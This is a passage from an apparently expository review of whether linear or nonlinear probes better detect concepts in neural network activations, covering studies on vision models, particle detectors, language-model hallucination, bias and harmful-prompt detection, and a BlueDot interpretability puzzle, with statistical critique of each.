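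Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The experiment probably overstates this, because the second probe's training data was selected using the first probe. The first probe's mistakes are photographs that lie far along its own direction, so a probe trained to recognize them will recover part of that direction, whatever it represents. Still, something in ordinary photographs without horses must move them along the "horse" direction, and 74% is too high to dismiss. If linear and nonlinear probes perform equally well on such a label, both could be recognizing fields and fences.

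### What the paired tests found

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested their conclusion with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each attribute, they subtracted one probe's AUC from the other's. The test ranks these differences by absolute value and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. The p-value is the probability of getting a rank sum at least as extreme as the observed one if neither probe tended to do better, so that each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative.

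| Model | Linear probe | CelebA, against TabPFN | CelebA, against RBF SVM | ISIC, against TabPFN | ISIC, against RBF SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | SVM | 0.000 | 0.329 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| DINOv2 | Logistic regression | 0.595 | 0.001 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| CLIP | SVM | 0.070 | 0.007 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| CLIP | Logistic regression | 0.918 | 0.127 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| SigLIP | SVM | 0.512 | 0.054 | 0.250 | 0.875 |
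| SigLIP | Logistic regression | 0.634 | 0.104 | 0.125 | 1.000 |

The text accompanying these results says that all the p-values for the linear SVM and logistic regression are above 0.05, but three of the twelve on CelebA are below it (0.000, 0.001 and 0.007). Even if the threshold is lowered to 0.05/12, or about 0.004, to account for the twelve tests, two of the three are still below it. The claim that the tests found no significant difference is therefore wrong, at least for DINOv2.

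The p-values don't show which probe did better. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that the nonlinear probes won slightly more often overall, and that TabPFN generally beat the RBF SVM. On DINOv2, logistic regression was close to TabPFN, and the linear SVM was close to the RBF SVM. Both significant differences were between a probe in the first pair and a probe in the second. The simplest explanation is that TabPFN and logistic regression both did slightly better than the two SVMs. If so, one significant result favours a nonlinear probe and the other favours a linear one. Either way, the differences are small, since all four averages round to 0.88.

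The ISIC tests could not have found a significant difference because they covered only four attributes. Four differences have 2⁴ = 16 equally likely patterns of signs. In the most extreme result, all four have the same sign, which happens in two of the 16 patterns, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/16 = 0.125. On SigLIP, the comparison of logistic regression with TabPFN gave this minimum, so one of them did better on all four attributes. The comparison of the linear SVM with TabPFN gave 0.250, the next lowest possible value, which occurs when only the smallest difference goes the other way.

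The sparse probe was worse than the nonlinear probes, so it can be used to check whether the tests detect a real difference. On CelebA, its average AUC was 0.03 or 0.04 below theirs, and every p-value was below 0.001. On ISIC with DINOv2, its average AUC was 0.07 below theirs, but the p-value was 0.125. Because the ISIC test missed a gap that large, a nonsignificant result there is not evidence that linear probes match nonlinear ones.

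Even the CelebA p-values are inexact and probably too small, because the calculation treats the 39 differences as independent when the attributes overlap. Lipstick and heavy makeup, for example, appear in many of the same photographs, so a probe that does well on one will probably do well on the other.

A paired test can also compare two probes on one attribute, using the individual photographs. Suppose both probes are right on 850 of 1,000 held-out photographs and both are wrong on 90. Of the remaining 60, the nonlinear probe alone is right on 40 and the linear probe alone on 20, so their accuracies are 0.89 and 0.87. If the probes had been tested on separate sets of photographs, this difference of 0.02 would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero. But if the probes were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the right one in each of the 60 disagreements, and the nonlinear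 probe's 40 is 2.6 standard deviations above the expected 30. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some photographs being harder than others. For AUC, repeatedly resampling the photographs and recomputing both probes' scores on each sample has the same benefit.

### Testing for equivalence

A p-value above 0.05 means the data are compatible with no difference between two probes, but they may also be compatible with a large difference, as on ISIC. Showing that the probes perform about equally well requires an equivalence test.

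She first chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter to her, such as 0.02 in AUC. She has to choose it before seeing the results, or she could pick a margin that her data satisfy. She then tests two hypotheses: that the nonlinear probe is better by at least 0.02, and that it is worse by at least 0.02. If she can reject both at the 5% level, she concludes that the average gap is smaller than 0.02 in either direction. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02.

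Suppose that the average gap is 0.005 and the gaps on individual attributes have a standard deviation of 0.015. The conclusion depends on the number of attributes:

| Attributes | 90% interval for the average gap | Ordinary test | Equivalence test, margin 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39 | 0.001 to 0.009 | Significant difference (p ≈ 0.04) | Equivalent |
| 4 | −0.013 to 0.023 | No significant difference | Not shown to be equivalent |

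With 39 attributes, the ordinary significance test shows that the gap between the probes isn't exactly zero, and the equivalence test shows that it is too small to matter in practice. Four attributes are too few for either test to establish anything.

Zaigrajew and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their CelebA results would probably pass one with a margin of 0.02. The average gaps are below 0.01, so the confidence interval would fit inside the margin if the gaps on individual attributes had a standard deviation below about 0.037. The average gaps are therefore better evidence of parity on CelebA than the p-values. Passing the test would show only that the probes, as trained on 1,000 photographs, have nearly the same average AUC. The best possible AUC could still be higher than either probe's, and the gap on a particular attribute could exceed the margin.

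### Particle tracks and untrained networks

Linear and nonlinear probes perform differently on some kinds of data. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues, 2026) compares them on networks that process data from time projection chambers. These are gas-filled particle detectors that record the path of a charged particle as a set of points in three dimensions, with the amount of charge at each point.

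One task, from an experiment with magnesium-20, is to distinguish protons of two energies from each other and from alpha particles. The other, from an experiment with oxygen-16, is to classify events as having up to two tracks, three tracks, or four or five. Wheeler and colleagues used a ResNet with 21 million parameters, which combines information from neighbouring points, and a PointNet with 84,000, which processes each point separately and then keeps the maximum of each feature. Both output 512 numbers. They trained each network on a simpler two-class version of the task, froze it, and fitted a linear SVM and an RBF SVM to its output for the three-class version. They also fitted both kinds of SVM to the output of untrained networks with random weights.

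The table gives mean accuracy over five runs. The gains are in percentage points and are calculated from the unrounded accuracies. Always predicting the most common class would score 54.3% on magnesium and 48.2% on oxygen.

| Task | Network | Weights | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnesium | ResNet | Random | 91.1% | 93.2% | +2.1 |
| Magnesium | ResNet | Trained | 97.8% | 98.0% | +0.2 |
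| Magnesium | PointNet | Random | 99.8% | 99.3% | −0.5 |
| Magnesium | PointNet | Trained | 99.99% | 99.99% | 0.0 |
| Oxygen | ResNet | Random | 60.1% | 66.5% | +6.4 |
| Oxygen | ResNet | Trained | 70.1% | 78.2% | +8.1 |
| Oxygen | PointNet | Random | 80.1% | 83.9% | +3.8 |
| Oxygen | PointNet | Trained | 83.5% | 88.9% | +5.3 |

With three of the four networks, the linear SVM leaves almost no room for improvement on magnesium, partly because of how Wheeler and colleagues made the labels. They plotted each event's range against its energy and kept those that fell into three tight groups, so the classes were already well separated by two simple properties of the track. The oxygen labels came from people counting tracks by eye.

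A linear probe on an untrained PointNet reaches 99.8% on magnesium, so the architecture and input can be enough to produce high linear accuracy, even if the network hasn't learned to encode the concept as a direction. SWORDBENCH includes no untrained networks, so its results can't separate what DINOv2 learned from what an untrained network with the same architecture would provide.

Random networks are just as useful for interpreting a gap. The gain on oxygen is weak evidence that training made the ResNet encode the number of tracks nonlinearly, because 6.4 of the 8.1 points were there before training. For PointNet, it was 3.8 of 5.3 points. In both cases training added less than two points to the gain, and for the trained ResNet each probe's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points.

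On other tasks, training made a larger difference. Wheeler and colleagues tested their oxygen-trained ResNet on data from a magnesium-21 experiment, where the task is again to tell apart alpha particles and protons of two energies. When the ResNet had random weights, the linear and RBF SVMs scored 85.2% and 85.0%. After it was trained on oxygen, they scored 87.9% and 93.7%. So training on one task made information about another easier to extract, much more so for the nonlinear probe.

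The SVM settings weaken all these comparisons. Wheeler and colleagues tuned neither probe, using *C* = 1 for both SVMs and the default γ throughout. The oxygen data contain only 2,458 events, which leaves fewer than four training events per column, whereas the magnesium data contain 34,579. An untuned linear probe is more likely to overfit on the smaller dataset. Gao and colleagues found with language models that poor tuning alone can create a gap of several points.

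Accuracy can also overstate the RBF SVM's advantage. On oxygen with the random ResNet, its accuracy was 6.4 points higher than the linear SVM's, but its macro-F1 was lower (0.49 against 0.51). Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, so the RBF SVM probably did better on the common classes and worse on a rare one. With the other three networks in the oxygen comparison, the RBF SVM scored higher on both measures.

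The oxygen labels may also create a gap even if the encoding is linear. Suppose the number of tracks increases steadily along a single direction. Events with three tracks then lie between the other two classes, and no single flat boundary can separate them from both. Linear classifiers that separate each class from the rest would do badly on the middle class, while an RBF SVM could enclose it. Predicting the number of tracks with linear regression would avoid this problem. But the problem can't explain every gap that Wheeler and colleagues found. In a boron-10 experiment with only two classes, three tracks and four tracks, the RBF SVM still reached 95.0% accuracy on the PointNet trained on oxygen, compared with 89.9% for the linear SVM.

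## Comparisons on language model activations

Researchers who probe language models usually compare a linear probe with a small neural network, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), rather than with an RBF SVM. No published study seems to have run TabPFN on a language model's activations. In the most similar test, Lafrance ran TabICL on text activations and found that TabICL did no better than logistic regression.

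A language model computes a separate activation vector for every token, which is a word or part of a word. To get one vector per text, researchers usually take the last token's vector or average all the tokens' vectors. This choice can affect the results as much as the choice of probe.

### True and false answers

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared linear probes with MLPs on three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight. Each text was a prompt followed by a true or false answer, and the probes used the activations at the answer's last token. The MLP had two hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. The table averages the results over the three models, using each probe's best layer.

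| Dataset | Linear AUC | MLP AUC | Linear accuracy | MLP accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (answers that mimic human errors) | 0.911 | 0.916 | 81.1% | 82.2% |
| HaluEval (questions with a supporting passage) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.945 | 0.946 | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Synthetic statements (capitals, chemical symbols) | 0.999 | 1.000 | 93.6% | 98.5% |

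In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the AUCs of the linear probe and the MLP are within 0.010 of each other. The MLP's accuracy is almost five points higher on the synthetic statements, but the linear probe's AUC there is 0.999, so moving its threshold would remove most of its errors. The accuracy gap is therefore not evidence of a curved encoding. The threshold may be off because training was short. With 280 training answers in batches of 128, 30 passes over the data give only about 90 weight updates.

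On HaluEval and the synthetic statements, the linear probe's AUC is so high that a nonlinear probe could barely improve on it. A larger improvement is possible on TruthfulQA, but the experiment could easily have missed it. These models have 3,584 or 4,096 activations per layer, so there were at least 12 activations per training answer. Each test set had only 80 answers, so an AUC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. Comparing both probes on the same answers removes some of that noise, but probably not enough to detect a gap of one or two points.

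### A dataset with a known ceiling

The best possible AUC is usually unknown, but in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) built a dataset for which it is known. They generated sentences about people and labeled them by gender, race, religion or age. Some sentences contained a marker such as "man" or "woman". The rest used neutral words such as "person" and had random labels, so no probe could predict those labels better than chance.

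If 30% of the sentences have markers, a random positive sentence and a random negative one are both neutral with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The probe can do no better than chance on these pairs. It can order every other pair correctly by scoring neutral sentences between the marked negative and marked positive ones. The best possible AUC is therefore 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755.

The true gap between linear and nonlinear probes should be close to zero here. When every sentence had a marker, linear probes scored 1.000 for all four attributes on all six language models. In 22 of these 24 cases, the neutral sentences also lay between the two groups along the direction that separates them.

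With 300 sentences, 30% of which had markers, the linear probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73, or 0.03 to 0.08 below the ceiling. Hai and Li then trained an RBF SVM and an MLP with one hidden layer on datasets in which 10%, 30% or 100% of the sentences had markers. Across these 72 settings, the SVM's AUC was lower than the linear probe's by a median of 0.068, and the MLP's by a median of 0.015. The SVM never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005, but the MLP did in four settings, three of them on BERT-base, whose linear probes fell furthest below the ceiling. The MLP probably did better in those four because the linear probes were poorly fitted or by chance, rather than because the encoding was nonlinear.

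*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also found that a nonlinear probe did worse than a linear one, in this case at detecting from activations whether a model has been exposed to instructions planted in the material it reads. Averaged over four layers, the AUC was 0.964 for the linear probe and 0.897 for an MLP with residual connections. But the comparison used the same learning rate and ten passes over the data for every probe, and settings that suit a linear probe may not suit an MLP.

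### Seventeen properties of text

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared logistic regression with a two-layer MLP on 17 properties of text, including academic tone, toxicity and hedging. It used activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, averaged over the tokens of each passage. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. For each property, it used five-fold cross-validation on about 1,400 passages.

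Agarwal's rule was to flag a property as nonlinear if the MLP's AUC was at least 0.03 higher than the linear probe's, although an appendix caption gives the threshold as 0.02. Six properties were flagged on Llama and Gemma: legal formality, frustration, film-review sentiment, toxicity, deference and negation. But the paper also reports that the MLP did worse than the linear probe on legal formality and negation. These two may have been flagged because large differences in either direction counted.

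That leaves frustration, sentiment, toxicity and deference as candidates for nonlinear encoding. The benchmark's average AUCs for these four are between 0.70 and 0.90, so the appendix's reason for dismissing the flagged properties, that both probes were near chance, does not apply to them. A modest nonlinear gap is therefore plausible for all four, but poor tuning could also explain it, as it explained the gap that Gao and colleagues measured on hate speech.

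Agarwal considers causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and negation too weakly represented for any probe to detect. But the first four have average AUCs between 0.39 and 0.41, well below chance. Guessing on 1,400 passages would rarely give an AUC below 0.47, so a probe that scores 0.39 has learned a pattern that tends to rank passages in the wrong order.

The likely cause is how the benchmark produces its negative examples. For all five properties, each one is a positive example with words such as "because" or "perhaps" removed or replaced. The two versions have almost the same activations but opposite labels. If cross-validation puts one version in the training set and holds out the other, a probe that relies on similarity will give the held-out version the wrong label, as may have happened to xRFM on CounterFact.

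The MLP's scores support this. On these five properties, its AUC was 0.008 to 0.18 lower than the linear probe's. An MLP that had only fitted noise would score around 0.5, but an AUC 0.18 below the linear probe's would be nearer 0.2. Hai and Li kept both versions of each sentence in the same fold, and their linear probes separated "man" from "woman" perfectly. Their sentences were much shorter, though, so each word affected the average more. Even so, Agarwal's low scores are weak evidence that the models fail to encode causation or hedging.

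### Harmful prompts with 69,000 examples

The best evidence for a gap on language models comes from *Beyond Linear Probes* by Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts. They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, fit the probes on 80% of the training prompts, and used the rest for validation.

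Their nonlinear probe is a polynomial that starts from the linear score and adds terms of higher order:

*s*(*h*) = *w*₀ + *w*·*h* + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (*u*ₖᵣ·*h*)ᵏ

Here *k* runs from 2 to 5 and *r* from 1 to 64. For each order *k*, the probe projects the activations onto 64 learned directions, raises each projection to the power *k* and takes a weighted sum. It can represent XOR with two directions, because the product of two activations *a* and *b* equals ((*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²)/4. A full second-order polynomial on Gemma's 5,376 activations would need about 14 million coefficients, whereas 64 directions need about 344,000.

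Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear probe first, froze it, and then added higher-order terms one order at a time. They also trained MLPs with about as many parameters as the polynomial. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. F1 is high only if a probe catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms.

| Model | Linear, validation | MLP, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, test |
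| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 98.31 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 97.57 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.21 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 97.12 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

On the validation prompts, both nonlinear probes beat the linear one on all four models. The linear scores are already high, which leaves little room for improvement, but the polynomial probe closes between 24% and 44% of the gap between the linear score and 100. With about 17,000 validation prompts, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Poor tuning of the linear probe is also a less likely explanation than in the smaller studies, because Oldfield and colleagues tried six penalty strengths for it. But they tried 27 combinations of settings for each nonlinear probe, so choosing the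 best on the validation set slightly favours those probes.

The polynomial's average lead is 1.3 points on the validation set but 0.9 on the test set, where it almost disappears on Qwen3. The random split may have put similar prompts in both the training and validation sets, which could have helped the more flexible probes. They might lose this advantage on the separately collected test prompts.

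The test gap also depends on the layer. In the table, Llama-3.2-3B is probed at layer 16, where the polynomial leads by 1.24 points. In a wider search over layers, the linear probe did best at layer 12, where it scored 84.62 against the polynomial's 84.78. If the layer can be chosen freely, then, a linear probe does almost as well as the polynomial on the test set, but the validation gap at layer 12 was still 1.7 points.

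On layer 40 of Gemma, the linear probe had a test score of 86.86, a separate probe that used only pairwise products of activations scored 87.82, and the fifth-order polynomial scored 88.50. Pairwise products may therefore account for more than half of the polynomial's gain over the linear probe. Adding an order did not always improve the score, and the gains levelled off when Oldfield and colleagues continued to the tenth order.

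The polynomial trained on layer 40 also did better than the linear probe on ToxicChat, a dataset of user prompts that neither had seen in training. The polynomial caught 82.2% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless ones, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. Changing the linear probe's threshold could improve one of its figures only by worsening the other, so the polynomial's advantage can't be due to the threshold alone.

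### Spatial information

A nonlinear probe can score higher without changing a study's conclusions. When Yang and colleagues studied viewpoint rotation, small neural networks were more accurate overall than linear probes. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better than LLaMA2-7B with both kinds of probe, and its accuracy rose up to layer 20 and then fell with both. This agreement may be enough for comparing models or layers, but it doesn't show that the linear probe extracts everything the nonlinear one can.

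*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a linear probe could predict the coordinates of places from a model's last hidden states, but an MLP was more accurate. In a model trained on shortest-path routes, the linear probe's average error rose from 3.01 to 18.68. The higher error could reflect a real nonlinear encoding of position.

The study also used probes to predict the distance between two places from both places' activations joined together. The linear probe did poorly, with an R² of 0.20 (where 1 is perfect), but this is weak evidence about how the model encodes either place. If the coordinates of the places are (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂), the distance is √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²). Even if the model encodes all four coordinates linearly, no weighted sum of them gives the distance. A place further east is closer to some places and further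 from others, so if the places are spread evenly around a centre, the best linear prediction is the same distance for every pair. A fairer test would be to predict the four coordinates with linear probes and then calculate the distance from them.

### Combining tokens

A similar problem arises when a probe combines the activations of several tokens. Suppose a passage has 400 tokens and the concept is whether it contains a causal connective such as "because". At such a word, the activations shift by 1 along a fixed direction, and at every token they vary randomly along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. A linear probe can detect the word almost perfectly from the activations at that word.

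If the researcher averages the activations over the passage, the signal shrinks to 1/400 = 0.0025, while the noise shrinks only to 0.1/√400 = 0.005. A linear probe on the average then has an AUC of about 0.64. A probe that computes the same linear score for each token and takes the largest would be nearly perfect, because the largest of 400 noise values is usually about 0.3. Taking the maximum is nonlinear, so a researcher could report a gap of 0.36 between linear and nonlinear probes even though the concept has a single direction.

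An attention probe is a smoother version of this. Its score is

*s* = Σₜ *a*ₜ (*w*·*h*ₜ) + *b*

where *h*ₜ is the activation vector of token *t*. The weights *a*ₜ are positive, sum to 1 and depend on the activations through a softmax of *q*·*h*ₜ, where *q* is another learned vector. The probe is nonlinear in the whole set of tokens because it learns which ones matter, but it extracts the concept from each token with the same linear weights *w*. If it beats a linear probe on averaged activations, the researcher should compare it with an attention probe that replaces *w*·*h*ₜ with a small neural network. Only a gap between these two probes would suggest that the individual vectors encode the concept nonlinearly.

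Agarwal's main experiment shows how much a linear probe's performance depends on the way a passage is reduced to one vector. It compares 19 methods. On properties of intermediate difficulty, the best method beat using the last token's activations by 0.042 to 0.113 in AUC, which is more than most of the gaps between linear and nonlinear probes on language models. Using the first token gave chance performance, because it is a start marker that contains nothing about the passage.

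The best method, hierarchical pooling, splits a passage into four chunks of equal length, averages the tokens in each, and then averages the four results. This gives the same vector as averaging all the tokens if their number is a multiple of four, and a slightly different one otherwise. Yet hierarchical pooling has a mean AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.770 for the ordinary average. Such similar inputs should produce almost identical scores, so differences of about 0.01 in this benchmark may come from the implementation or from noise.

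Oldfield and colleagues, Hai and Li, and Agarwal (in the linearity check) all gave the linear and nonlinear probes the same activations, averaged over tokens. Neither kind of probe could learn which tokens to use, so that cannot explain the gaps between them. However, the results apply to averages rather than to the activations of individual tokens.

### Nonlinear training, linear detection

Some methods train with a nonlinear function but detect the concept with a linear map. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) used such a method in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* and concluded that multilingual BERT encodes at least some syntactic information nonlinearly.

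They started from a linear probe that Hewitt and Manning designed to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence. The tree links each word to the words it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. The probe learns a matrix *B* so that the distance *D* = ‖*Bh*ᵢ − *Bh*ⱼ‖ between the transformed activations approximates the distance in the tree. An algorithm reconstructs the tree by connecting all the words so that the total distance is as small as possible.

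White and colleagues replaced *D* with a distance based on the RBF kernel, whose square is

2 − 2 exp(−*D*² / 2σ²)

This significantly increased the percentage of links the probe recovered correctly in all six languages tested. The other measure in the table is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Language | Correct links, linear | Correct links, RBF | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, RBF |
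| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basque | 58.4% | 61.0% | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0% | 62.8% | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9% | 63.1% | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6% | 71.9% | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5% | 57.0% | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9% | 61.7% | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The gains are large, but they don't show that the encoding is nonlinear. The RBF distance always increases with *D*. If σ = 1, for example, *D* values of 1, 2 and 3 give squared RBF distances of 0.79, 1.73 and 1.98. For any given *B*, both probes therefore rank all pairs of words in the same order. The reconstructed tree and the rank correlation depend only on that order, so a linear probe with the matrix that the RBF probe learned would get the same scores.

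The improvement must therefore come from learning a better *B*. The linear probe's training penalizes errors on distant pairs of words as well as neighbouring ones. The squared RBF distance can never exceed 2, so training the RBF probe focuses on words that are close together in the tree. White and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the percentage of correct links improved more consistently than the rank correlation, which fell in three languages. They also speculate that BERT encodes syntax in an "RBF-like space" because its attention mechanism resembles an RBF kernel, but the results can be explained without this.

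Recursive feature machines, the family of methods that includes xRFM, can cause the same confusion. They fit a kernel predictor, measure which directions in activation space change its output most, rescale the activations to emphasize those directions, and repeat. The predictor is a nonlinear probe, but a researcher who scores new texts by projecting their activations onto the most important direction is using a linear probe trained in an unusual way. If that linear probe beats logistic regression, she has found a better direction, which is not evidence against a linear encoding.

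### Concept, sample size or probe?

The table summarizes the comparisons. A positive gap means that the nonlinear probe did better.

| Study | Models | Concept | Nonlinear probe | Training examples | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aiersilan | Three chat models, 7–8B | True or false answer | MLP | 280 | −0.002 to +0.010 AUC |
| Hai and Li | Six models, up to 7B | Gender, race, religion, age | RBF SVM | 240 per fold | −0.068 AUC (median) |
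| Hai and Li | Same | Same | MLP | 240 per fold | −0.015 AUC (median) |
| Agarwal | Three models, 7–9B | 17 properties of text | MLP | About 1,120 per fold | Possibly +0.03 AUC or more on four properties |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Four models, 3–30B | Harmful prompt | Polynomial | About 69,000 | +0.5 to +2.1 F1 points (validation), 0.0 to +1.4 (test) |
| White and colleagues | Multilingual BERT | Grammatical tree | RBF distance | Up to 9,600 sentences | +2.6 to +8.4 points of correct links |

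Excluding the syntax study, whose gap has another explanation, nonlinear probes gain an advantage as the training set grows, as they would if the true gap were small. They tie or lose with 240 or 280 training examples, show signs of an advantage on a few properties with about 1,120, and do better on all four models with 69,000. Only Oldfield and colleagues had more training examples than columns, with about 13 prompts per column on Gemma.

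But the studies also tested different concepts. When nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones, the label often depended on a particular word, such as "woman" or the name of a capital city. Nonlinear probes did better on toxicity, deference, sentiment and harmfulness, which are broader judgments. Harmfulness also covers many different things. On Gemma, the polynomial probe was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts involving social stereotypes or private information about individuals, a far larger gain than it made overall.

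A nonlinear probe can outperform a linear one on a broad concept even if each part of the concept has its own direction. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of harm, and each shifts the activations by 1 along a separate direction, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. The best linear probe adds up all ten directions, so their noise combines to a standard deviation of 0.2 × √10 ≈ 0.63. A nonlinear probe can check whether the activation is high along any one direction, and will make far fewer mistakes. The linear probe would therefore do worse on the label "harmful" even though every specific kind of harm is linearly accessible.

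The type of nonlinear probe seems to matter less, except that the RBF SVM did worst in the only study that trained both it and an MLP on the same data. With plenty of data, Oldfield and colleagues' MLP and polynomial probes had almost identical validation scores, so the gap between linear and nonlinear probes in that study doesn't depend on one kind of nonlinear probe.

Two experiments on WildGuardMix could distinguish between the remaining explanations. The first is to train the same probes on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 prompts, which would show whether the gap grows with sample size when the concept is fixed. The second is to train a separate linear probe for each category of harm and take the highest score, which would show whether the gap comes from combining categories. If the linear probes together performed as well as the polynomial probe, the models could be encoding each kind of harm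 as a direction, even though no single direction captures harmfulness as a whole.

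## Cases where the encoding is known to be nonlinear

Nobody knows how a language model encodes harmfulness, so we can't check whether the polynomial probe outperforms the linear one on WildGuardMix because the encoding is nonlinear. In some smaller cases, researchers know the encoding because they built it into a network or worked it out later. They can then check the conclusion drawn from comparing linear and nonlinear probes against the known encoding, and it is sometimes wrong.

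### One feature out of eight

The comparison worked best on *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot trained a small network to predict eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food, a country or a person. A frozen sentence encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and five more layers turn those into eight predictions. BlueDot told entrants that after one of the layers, seven features were each represented by a direction and one was not, and asked them to find the exception and describe its geometry.

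That layer has 64 activations. For seven of the features, a linear probe and a small neural network both had AUCs of at least 0.995, within 0.001 of each other. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the neural network had an AUC of 0.987.

The gap here can't come from bad tuning. The network's own predictions for "country" are about 96% accurate and depend only on these 64 numbers, so the best possible accuracy from those numbers must be at least that high. The later layers act as a nonlinear probe that is already trained. Researchers who probe for concepts such as glasses or hedging rarely have this kind of lower bound, because the network's task may not require it to output the concept.

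The result depended heavily on the layer. Linear probes for "country" had an accuracy of 0.99 one layer earlier, 0.43 at this layer and 0.96 one layer later. It also depended on whether the activations came from before or after this layer's ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Before the ReLU, 53 of the 64 numbers were negative for nearly every text, and a linear probe could predict "country" from those 53 alone with an accuracy of 0.981. The ReLU removed this information and left only the nonlinear encoding.

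### From a gap to a shape

A gap between the nonlinear and linear classifiers shows that a curved boundary works better than a flat one, but it doesn't show the shape of the curve. One solver of the puzzle started with the simplest explanations. The first was that "country" combined two other labels, as in "food or person but not both". He tried AND, OR and XOR on each of the 21 pairs of other features, but the best of these 63 combinations matched the "country" label only 51.2% of the time. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average activation vector was no better than guessing. The length of the activation vector partly predicted the label, with an AUC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country tend to have shorter vectors.

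He then fitted a quadratic boundary, whose score is

*s*(*h*) = *h*ᵀ*Ah* + *w*·*h* + *b*

where *A* is a symmetric matrix. This is logistic regression with extra columns for the squares and products of the activations. On all 64 activations it would need 2,080 extra columns, but on the first eight principal components it needs only 36. The AUC rose to 0.973.

The matrix *A* describes the shape of the boundary. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions *q*ᵢ, its eigenvectors, with a number λᵢ for each, so that

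*h*ᵀ*Ah* = Σ λᵢ(*q*ᵢ·*h*)²

The signs and sizes of these eigenvalues distinguish several simple encodings. In this table, *u* and *v* are projections of the activations onto two perpendicular directions:

| Encoding | Quadratic score | Large eigenvalues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from zero along one direction | −*u*² | One |
| Distance from the centre of a plane | −*u*² − *v*² | Two, equal, with the same sign |
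| XOR of two directions | *uv* | Two, equal in size, with opposite signs |

For "country", one eigenvalue was −8.47, more than three times the size of any other. The score is therefore high when the projection onto that eigenvector is close to zero. This projection alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

The eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe's direction for "food", and no more than 0.4 with any other feature's. The solver therefore tried the food direction itself. The square of the projection onto it predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976, slightly better than the whole quadratic fit. The network was using one direction for two features, roughly like this:

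| Position along the food direction | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Country | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Position squared | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The sign of the position encodes "food" and its magnitude encodes "country". Texts with and without a country have the same average position, so a linear probe cannot separate them. The two labels were independent in the data, with 365 to 386 texts in each of the four combinations, so the network wasn't relying on a correlation between them.

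A single direction describes the encoding of "country" well but not completely. Another solver trained a small network on the activations projected onto a few learned directions. It predicted "country" with 0.947 accuracy from one direction and 0.973 from two. In the plane defined by those two directions, texts that mention a country lie near the centre and the others lie further out, while a text's angle around the centre depends on food and sentiment.

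The size of an eigenvalue depends on the scale of the activations. A direction with very little variance can have a large eigenvalue and hardly affect the score, so it is safer to test each projection separately, as the solver did. On layers too wide for a full quadratic fit, the second-order terms in Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe could be used instead. Comparing the directions in those terms with linear probes for particular kinds of harm might explain part of the gap on WildGuardMix.

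The puzzle shows that the comparison can detect a nonlinear encoding under good conditions, with few activations and a pattern that lies mostly along high-variance directions (two principal components were enough for an AUC of 0.86). It is not evidence that ordinary training produces such encodings, because BlueDot deliberately built the network to be an exception, and 64 activations are more than enough for eight separate directions.

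### Othello and the choice of label

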